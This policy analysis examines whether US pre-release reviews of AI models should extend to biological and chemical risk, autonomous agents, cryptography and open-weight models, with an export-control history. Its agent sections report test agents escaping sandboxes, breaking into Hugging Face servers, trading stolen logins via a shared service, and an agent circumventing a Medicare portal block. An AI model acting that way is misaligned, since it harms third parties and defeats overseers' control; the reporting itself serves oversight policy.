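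In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at the lower threshold but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

These judgements rest on fairly little evidence from tests with people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* points out that the human tests of Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed its help with chemical weapons. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's technical report, describes an earlier trial by the company in which participants who wrote virology protocols with the first Mythos model averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

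The public evidence on chemistry is thinner still. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing protocols in both biology and chemistry, but there seems to be no chemical counterpart to Hong's trial. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in February that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in tests where they operated a computer. This is evidence about the models' willingness to help, but it doesn't show how useful the help would have been to a chemist.

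### Anthropic's September report

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the cases, but in at least one case the users came back.

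That case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, which would give the virus new or stronger properties. A military research institute would host the work. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't sell Claude. The platform's developer regained access within days of being banned, and used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse.

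The second researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept this researcher on two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. In the third case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a full grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins in projects with largely medical aims. The filters mostly let them continue, because Anthropic had built the filters to keep novices away from known weapons.

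Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is better evidence that state-linked scientists want American models than that the models have brought anyone closer to a weapon, and Anthropic makes the same distinction. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work, but nobody else could have seen most of this activity.

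A release review would have done little about these cases. The researchers used models that were already on sale, some of them old, and hid their own locations. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, also called for limiting such tools to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026).

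### Biological design models

General chatbots learn mainly from text, while biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences. These design models predict what a sequence does or propose new sequences. A drug company might use such a model to design an enzyme.

A threshold based on frontier status could easily miss biological and chemical capabilities. The nonprofit Arc Institute released Evo 2, a model of DNA, with open weights in February 2025. It has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Training took about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the rule of thumb for training compute, about 1/45 of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's law. Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered Evo 2, but Trump had revoked the order a month earlier. Evo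 2 apparently also falls outside the August framework, which covers only closed models.

The Arc Institute voluntarily excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data as a precaution, but other developers are free to include them.

These tools usually need a skilled user, but a general model can increasingly operate them for a beginner. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have capabilities that evaluators miss when they test each part separately. Testers of a frontier model should therefore give it the biological tools that anyone can download, just as they would give it a debugger in a hacking test.

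General models are also becoming good at design. *Section 2* reports that the first Mythos model beat three quarters of a comparison group of leading American specialists on a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In the fourth of Anthropic's September cases, a researcher used Claude to build a specialised design tool, which may keep working after Anthropic bans the account.

For specialised models, it would make more sense to base a threshold on what they can design and the data they were trained on. Officials would still need laboratory work to know whether a dangerous-looking design works. They could get some protection without that knowledge, because a digital design is harmless until someone makes it, and many people would have to order DNA to make one.

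### Existing rules that could carry a review

The United States already regulates biological and chemical dangers, mostly through rules about money, materials and shipments. None requires developers to submit AI models, but officials could attach a model review to some of them.

| Rule | What it controls now | How it could support a model review | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-funding conditions | Work done with federal money | Grant holders could need an assessment before they post a biological design model | Companies that take no grants |
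| Select-agent rules | Possession and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins | Registered scientists could get less restricted models first | Unlisted agents and most drug researchers |
| Screening of DNA orders | Sales of synthetic DNA to customers with federal funding | Testers could use a new model's designs to check the screening software | Suppliers that don't screen; most of chemistry |
| Export lists | Listed pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment, and related technology | Commerce could require licences for some foreign uses | Americans; published information |

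Funding conditions suit biological design models best, because universities and nonprofits build many of them. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend funding for it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. A grant holder who breaks these rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. A similar penalty for releasing an unassessed model would give officials leverage over a university laboratory, but almost none over OpenAI.

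The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the select-agent programme. Laboratories must register, and staff who handle the listed agents must pass an FBI check. The government therefore already has a list of people it trusts with the pathogens themselves. A review of chemical capabilities would have less to build on, because Congress let the main security programme for high-risk chemical plants lapse in July 2023.

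A 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Trump's May 2025 order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise the framework, and the office missed the deadline. The July 2025 AI Action Plan, summarised in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), included biosecurity measures alongside national security assessments, and called for enforcing the screening requirement instead of trusting suppliers' promises.

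Export law is stronger for biological and chemical capabilities than it was for Fable 5. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of more than 40 governments, keeps common lists of dangerous pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment, and BIS puts them into American regulations. If Commerce argued that a model's answer was controlled technology, it could point to a specific listed item that the answer helped someone produce. Section 744.6 of those regulations bars Americans from knowingly supporting chemical or biological weapons programmes without a licence. It covers services, so Commerce wouldn't have to show that using a model is an export. But much of biology is already in published papers, which export law exempts, and a newly designed toxin may not be on any list.

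Commerce has also controlled biological software through the slower process that it skipped in June. In November 2020 it proposed controlling software for machines that assemble DNA as an emerging technology under § 4817, and after taking public comments it issued the final rule in October 2021. Eleven months is far too long for a single model release but short enough for a lasting rule on a type of tool.

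### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's clearest public step on biology and chemistry in 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, relies on the companies themselves. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

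The accord calls for four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

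The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard points out that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. It covers more dangers than the June order, but it gives officials no role in deciding when a model comes out or who gets it. An auditor who finds that a company's biology filter works as the company intended has no obvious basis for objecting that the filter lets too much through.

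Officials met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House announced deadlines for the first steps. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls in "critical areas". By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls. The White House, quoted by CNA, said they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

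TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the critical areas include cyber and biological security and that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. But IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), citing Semafor, reports that the signatories had not settled the full definition of these areas, so it is unclear whether chemical security will be included. The companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have to start without knowing which standards to apply.

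### The case for extending the review

Officials who review a frontier model for hacking already have access to the same model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Testing its biological capabilities in the same period would cost relatively little extra, and specialists from other agencies can already join CAISI's tests. The NSA is the wrong agency to decide on biological risks, but the order could assign that decision to another agency.

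The government also has information that companies can't get, because some of the most relevant details of past and present weapons programmes are secret. Anthropic's outside experts may not have had access to them. Government specialists could tell whether a model had supplied a missing step or repeated something that has been publicly available for decades. They could also apply the same test to every developer, whereas each company now sets its own threshold and chooses its own experts.

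A short delay could do some good in biology if officials used it to test safeguards. If Mythos 5 without safeguards could help a well-resourced group, public safety depends heavily on the filters around Fable 5. Testers can attack those filters without a laboratory, and the developer can repair them before release. Such repairs are the closest biology comes to the patching that makes a short review useful for cyber capabilities. In June, Anthropic trained a new filter against the Amazon jailbreak within 18 days. That was a cyber filter, but the company could presumably repair a biological one in a similar way.

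Waiting until after release to review a model is riskier in biology than in most fields. A company that withdraws a hosted model can't take back what users have already learned from it, and an epidemic may spread long after the company bans the user who helped start it.

### The case for a different instrument

A release review happens once, but people can misuse a model for as long as it is on sale. Banning them doesn't always keep them out, as the developer of the chikungunya platform showed. To stop such users, AI companies need to know who their customers are, watch for suspicious patterns over weeks and share what they find with competitors. Rules on customer checks and record-keeping would address this directly, and would also cover models that passed review years ago.

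Controls on materials would work regardless of which model someone used. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can catch a dangerous design from Claude, Evo 2 or a Chinese model whose developer never consulted the US government. A determined state could make its own DNA, so screening is most useful against individuals and small groups, who are also the people a general chatbot might help most.

A permanent review of access would also give officials a lot of power over science. Under the June order, they help pick a few dozen organisations for some weeks. In biology, they would decide, perhaps indefinitely, which researchers may use the best tools. An official could favour some universities or exclude foreign scientists for reasons unrelated to safety.

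Anthropic's June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes both legal duties on developers, including tests for catastrophic risks, and public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder. Such investment takes years, but it would also protect people against natural outbreaks and attacks using open-weight models.

On the present evidence, the government should extend its testing to biology and chemistry, focus mostly on safeguards, and not expect much from the delay. Customer verification and DNA screening would probably prevent more harm. But a simple identity check might have approved the people in Anthropic's five cases, who were working scientists, some backed by credible institutions. Somebody has to decide which institutions and programmes to refuse, and governments usually know more about those than AI companies do.

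## Could a release review cover autonomous agents, code-breaking and open-weight models?

The present review would need different changes to cover autonomous agents, code-breaking and open-weight models. Agents can break into other people's systems during testing, so a check just before release comes too late. A model can find a weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet, and that finding is dangerous even if the developer never releases the model. A check just before release does suit open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. But the August framework exempts them, and a US review can't bind developers in China, who make many of the best open-weight models.

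### The breach of Hugging Face

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The company ran the models in a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct connection to the internet.

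The agents could still download software packages through an internal service, and on 8 July they exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, might hold answers to their test. They broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July, first using login credentials they found on public web pages and then exploiting flaws in the platform. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). The platform disclosed a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

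Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The review under Executive Order 14409 works backwards from a planned release, so it had no starting point for this model.

The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone through government testing and went on public sale on 9 July, the day after the agents got out. This doesn't mean the government's testers made a mistake, because officials were considering what customers might do with the model, and the damage came from sandbox copies that no customer could use. Those copies ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI believes the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

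### The Medicare portal

An earlier breach happened during a research task rather than a hacking test. In June, as part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines. A statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some of the data. On 18 June the agent got around the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Three other Australian government systems may also have been affected.

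ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal held no individual medical or financial records, and that the agent saw only aggregate statistics and internal file names. But the government's systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while looking for misbehaviour by its models, and told the Australian agency by emailing a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Australia set up a task force to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether its laws were adequate.

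Other developers have had similar incidents. Forlini reports that Anthropic confirmed three, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Meta's models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### What a check on testing would require

To prevent such breaches, a check would have to come before a developer gives a capable agent tools, whether or not the company plans to sell the model. The order already lets a developer ask the NSA about a model still under development, so a designation could trigger stricter rules for internal use. But the NSA bases its decision on testing, which is itself the risky step. Officials would have to use early, less capable versions of a model to decide how carefully the company must contain later ones.

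A review triggered only by hacking ability would also be too narrow. The Medicare agent was looking up statistics, and OpenAI traces the first warning signs before the Hugging Face breach to a spreadsheet task in May. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science-news service, argued that evaluators must examine everything an agent does during a task, because a single output or benchmark score can't reveal a danger that develops over many steps. The same agent may behave very differently with other tools or more time.

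The rules would have to cover how companies run their tests. OpenAI's agents shared one set of credentials for the package service and used the service as a message board to exchange stolen logins and working attacks. Separate credentials would have made this harder. OpenAI concluded that security controls must be independent, so that a flaw in one doesn't defeat the others.

Someone also needs the authority and the duty to stop a test. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After the agents' activity crashed the package service on 4 July, the company closed several gaps and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. A rule requiring developers to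 suspend a test after any unauthorised internet access, until an independent team had found the cause, would have applied at least once before the breach.

Developers need to warn victims quickly too. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia after finding the Medicare breach, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A short deadline for a first warning, with details to follow, would give the victim time to fix the vulnerability while the developer finished investigating.

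Officials could not approve every internal test, because a large developer runs too many. Written standards, inspections and compulsory incident reports would be more practical. Six companies promised monitoring in the September accord, which is a partial step towards such a system, but the accord is not binding.

The same standards should cover the government's testers and private contractors. CAISI often examines models with their safeguards reduced, as OpenAI did in July. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* links some of the escapes by American models to misconfigured tests run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. A longer government review before release could therefore give models more chances to escape unless officials contain them better than the developers have.

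### The December cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, published by OpenAI, they wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

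The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them, and the affected systems need different cryptography. The replacements are NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The new findings do not affect those standards.

Three days earlier, the NSA and two other agencies had revealed that American AI companies had made such discoveries. They also expected the capabilities behind them to spread to criminals and foreign adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a discovery and said it was new and valid.

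Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and other large technology companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in backing the government's call to adopt the new standards, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, moved its deadline up from 2029 to 2027. Whitehouse said that about 70% of internet traffic in Britain already had post-quantum protection.

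### Why a finding is different from a model

A model review is based on the assumption that the danger begins when people can use the model. But a model might find a mathematical attack that fits in a short paper, and a thief who copied the paper could use the attack even if the developer kept the model private. If the developer released the model but kept the attack secret, a customer might use the model to find the same weakness.

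Defenders also need much longer than the review allows. OpenAI and Anthropic know exactly what the weaknesses are and still expect to take until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to the new standards. WSVN reports that American and British authorities had set a goal of the start of 2031 for organisations in general. Even a fast upgrade can't protect messages that spies have already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies collect encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later.

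Publishing an attack is sometimes better than keeping it secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with the first Mythos model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, thought this was an ideal time for AI to get good at code-breaking, because experts are still deciding which new algorithms to trust. Finding an attack on a candidate like HAWK at this stage can let people avoid adopting it.

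The government reportedly asked for limits on research, which goes further than a request about a release. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to limit the research to tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency. The companies appear to be continuing the research. Their statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

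If these reports are right, officials tried to influence what companies could study, which is more intrusive than delaying a product. Officials would also find limits on research harder to enforce than a delay, because the law protects research papers much better than models.

Some of the present review would still be useful for code-breaking. The NSA has the right experts and already works with the companies, which came forward voluntarily. Its testers could check whether a model due for release would lead customers to a known weakness, and whether the model's safeguards would stop them. The idea of trusted partners also applies, because cloud providers, browser makers and network companies can protect many users at once by upgrading first.

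A discovery, rather than a planned release, would have to trigger the review. Companies would need a secure way to report discoveries at any time and a deadline for doing so. Officials would then have to decide who else should know, such as allied governments and the people who write cryptographic standards, and when to tell the public.

The NSA should not make that decision alone, because it also breaks foreign codes and may benefit from a weakness that stays secret. Officials from several agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh disclosing software flaws known to the government against their intelligence value. A similar panel could consider mathematical findings, preferably with a deadline for reviewing each decision to keep one secret.

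### Why the framework exempts open-weight models

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Nobody can do the same with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released that month. Kimi K3 also got out of a sandbox, during a test by the American firm Frontier Security. The firm had blocked incoming connections but not outgoing ones, and the model looked up the test's answers on a public website, according to Business Standard. It didn't hack anyone, but people who download the model can run it with any tools they like and train it further to remove its refusals.

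Review before release is therefore more important for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Yet Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the August framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Officials told companies on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models were also exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

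No official seems to have explained the exemption publicly, but there are some likely reasons for it. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that month that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and warned that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation. Nvidia develops open-weight models and sells the chips that run them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a defender of open models, had met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week before the briefing, although this doesn't prove that he asked for the exemption. Chinese developers were also unlikely to join a voluntary American review.

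The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell reports that officials at the briefing said they were considering adding these models to the reviews. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported, citing the American press, that exempt models might face review if their capabilities improved sharply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants compulsory reviews of both open and closed models. That would close the gap left by the exemption, but it would also burden developers whose free models compete with Anthropic's products.

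### How far open models trail

In July, the US and British testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with leading American models in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Another simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table gives the results reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, with another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, for comparison.

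| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to take full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American model did so six or seven times. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. But the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access.

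The table overstates the gap for an ordinary criminal. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, but the public can't use them that way. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. A criminal without a jailbreak might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a much stronger American model.

The British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The Decoder considers the July results consistent with this estimate. The newest American models came out after that comparison. CAISI has since stopped publishing its evaluations, so the present gap is uncertain.

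### What a US review can achieve when foreign models are free

The most common objection to reviewing open-weight models is that it would restrain American developers while attackers downloaded a Chinese model. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that a ban on foreign open models would be unenforceable and people should prepare for powerful models without guardrails. The government could probably stop American businesses from building Chinese models into their products, but this would do little to stop hackers from using them.

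The objection is strong for a model that adds nothing to what people can already download, but much weaker for an American open-weight model far ahead of Kimi K3, because publishing it would give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Officials could therefore review only open-weight models that seem likely to beat the best existing ones at hacking, and most American open-weight developers would never have to take part.

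A review of closed models can still give defenders useful time. In the earlier example, trusted partners get a hosted model on 31 March and the public gets it on 13 April. If an equivalent open-weight model follows four to seven months after the public release, between 13 August and 13 November, the partners have 135 to 227 days to repair their systems before attackers can download the same abilities without safeguards. Only 13 of those days come from the partner phase, so American developers' technical lead matters much more than the length of the review. The full period is long enough to patch many software flaws, but probably not to replace the cryptography on millions of machines.

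The testing part of the review would work almost unchanged for American open-weight models. A developer could also offer hosted access to trusted partners first and publish the weights later. But testers would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, retrain the model for hacking and connect it to better tools. They would need to leave a margin for improvements that outsiders make after publication. If the model failed, keeping it hosted would usually be sensible, but officials could only ask for that under the present voluntary system.

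The government can't count on getting access to foreign models before release, but it can test the weights on the day they appear and tell defenders which attacks have become easier. Hospitals and small companies would benefit most from these warnings, since the weakly defended networks that Kimi K3 could already attack often belong to them.

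## What happened when encryption and hacking software were reviewed before export?

In both cases the US government began with a broad control and narrowed it after objections from people who needed the software for protection. In 2000 it replaced many encryption licences with a 30-day technical review, and in 2010 it dropped the wait for most products. It abandoned its first proposal for hacking tools, and a much narrower rule did not take effect until 2022. The encryption review is probably the closest American precedent for the review in Executive Order 14409, because both combine a 30-day period with a large role for the NSA.

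### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, governments and their armed forces were almost the only buyers of encryption equipment, so the State Department treated all of it as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that an exporter needed an individual licence naming the product and the customer, which could take weeks or months to get. The NSA advised the State Department on what to control. The law did not require the government to consider whether refusing a licence would keep the product from the buyer.

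When academics began publishing on cryptography in the 1970s, the NSA hoped for legal limits on their research. A committee recommended only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion. The government then relied on export law to slow the use of encryption. A typical computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making two versions of a product was expensive, so companies often sold the weaker export version to Americans too. Diffie and Landau judge that the policy achieved its aim for about forty years. They worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules, but the government later retreated from the policy, which fits their account of its drawbacks.

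In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with the software company RSA Data Security on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key, the length in the government's own civilian standard, would have taken 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) times as long, or roughly 5,500 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a special machine that broke a 56-bit key in under three days, and by then customers wanted 128 bits. The 40-bit threshold went out of date within a few years, much as the computing thresholds for AI models have.

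### The key-recovery bargain

At the end of 1996 President Bill Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), mass-market software with 40-bit keys could get through a one-time review in seven days. For two years companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to build or sell systems with key recovery, which would let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge. Commerce would renew this permission every six months if the company had met the milestones in its plan.

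Permission to sell one product therefore depended on promises about later ones. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls on Fable 5 similarly cited Anthropic's security commitments, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. These commitments were far milder than key recovery, which would have weakened the product itself. Commerce published the 1996 terms, so every company knew what it had to offer, but Anthropic reached its agreement in private.

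The bargain ended before its two years were up, when the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products in September 1998. A year later it dropped most limits based on key length. By then a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees and was on its way to the floor of the House. Diffie and Landau think the administration acted first because a new law would have reduced its discretion.

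### What the 30-day review involved

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January 2000. A company could now sell encryption of any strength to private customers in almost every country once it had gone through a technical review. The bureau, which became BIS in 2002, had to receive a form and a cover letter describing:

- the encryption methods and key lengths;
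- what the product did to data before and after encrypting it;
- how the company stopped users from changing the encryption.

For some products, officials also asked for the relevant source code. The company sent a second copy of everything to an "Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.

If the company heard nothing within 30 days of the bureau receiving a complete request, it could start exporting to non-government customers. According to the rule, the purpose of the review was to classify products, "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction", and a company could appeal against its classification. Selling to foreign governments still required a licence unless the bureau had classified the product as retail. *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000), the Commerce Department's guide for exporters, said that shipping after 30 days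 without a reply would not hurt a pending request for retail status.

The 30 days were not a firm limit. The bureau could suspend a company's eligibility if it thought the review was not going properly, and Diffie and Landau warned that such vague grounds could let officials treat companies differently. Under the current version of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, officials can put a request on hold, and days on hold don't count towards the 30. A company that files on 1 March and hears nothing can export on 31 March, but if officials put the request on hold for 14 days, it has to wait until 14 April. Officials can also ask for more information after the period ends and withdraw permission if the company doesn't supply it, a power that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) added.

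Freely published source code needed no review. The programmer only had to send the bureau a copy of the code or its web address by the time it was posted. Volunteers in many countries often wrote this software together, so there was often no single manufacturer to control. The *Bernstein* case had also cast doubt on the government's power over published code.

### How the encryption review shrank and spread

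In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of encryption controls among its members and close partners. The Clinton administration responded the next month, and its October rule let American companies ship most products to the 15 EU members and eight other countries as soon as they filed their paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) removed the 30-day wait for most products everywhere else. A company had to register once and send in a yearly list of its exports.

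Officials used the same rule to increase scrutiny of hacking tools, even as they narrowed the review of ordinary encryption. The rule added an entry for encryption products that could attack or disrupt networks, which needed a licence for sale to many foreign governments. It also kept the 30-day review for some products that analyse network weaknesses or collect evidence after a break-in. BIS could regulate these tools because they contained encryption, although the danger from an attack tool has little to do with keeping messages secret.

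### The attempt to control intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among several dozen states, added controls related to "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to take data or make the machine run someone else's instructions. The controls covered the systems used to deliver and command such software, and the technology for developing it. Governments wanted to limit tools for surveillance and espionage.

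The European Union adopted the changes in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog (2015). The US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its own rule on 20 May 2015, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The rule would have required a licence to export to every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions for the main hardware and software entries, as The Government Contractor, a legal newsletter, noted.

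BIS received almost 300 comments. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups them into three complaints: the entries covered more than the states intended, they would put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate work, and the control on development technology could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". The last complaint was probably the most serious. To get a flaw fixed, researchers often have to show a software company how an attacker would exploit it, and the same explanation can help someone write an attack. Under the proposal, a researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to send that explanation to a company in Germany.

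The government abandoned the proposal and renegotiated the controls with the other Wassenaar states in 2016 and 2017. The states agreed to describe the controlled tools more precisely and to exclude technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also excluded products limited to ordinary software updates. BIS put the new text into American rules in October 2021 and added an exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports".

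Under that exception, companies can send the controlled tools to most countries without a licence. It generally does not cover governments in countries of concern, or private customers in the more sensitive of those countries, such as China. Those private customers can still receive the tools for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's permission.

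BIS expected the rule to have little effect on industry because it covered so few products. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's analysis, warned that the exception would help with only a narrow group of exports because it depended so heavily on the facts of each sale. Both could be right, since few companies sold the controlled tools but those that did still needed careful legal advice. After a 45-day postponement, described in Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, the rule took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022) reports that BIS made further changes in May in response to comments.

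### The earlier reviews and the 2026 reviews

The table compares the encryption rule of January 2000 and the intrusion-software rule of 2021 with the measures of 2026.

| Point | Encryption | Intrusion software | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products that encrypt; published source code needed only a notice | Specified tools and technology, with defensive exclusions | Closed models above a secret threshold; two named models in the June order |
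| Who had to wait | Foreign customers | Foreign customers whose purchase needed a licence | Everyone, including Americans |
| If officials did not answer | The company could export to private customers after 30 days | Exports under the exception needed no answer; others needed a licence | The developer could legally release the model |
| Foreign availability | Clinton excluded it from consideration | States agreed on common controls | Not mentioned in Executive Order 14409; a required factor under § 4817 |
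| Defensive users | Most private customers qualified after the review | Written exceptions for defensive work | Officials cleared partners case by case |
| Rules | Published, with public comment | Published, with public comment | Framework unpublished; June letters sent privately |

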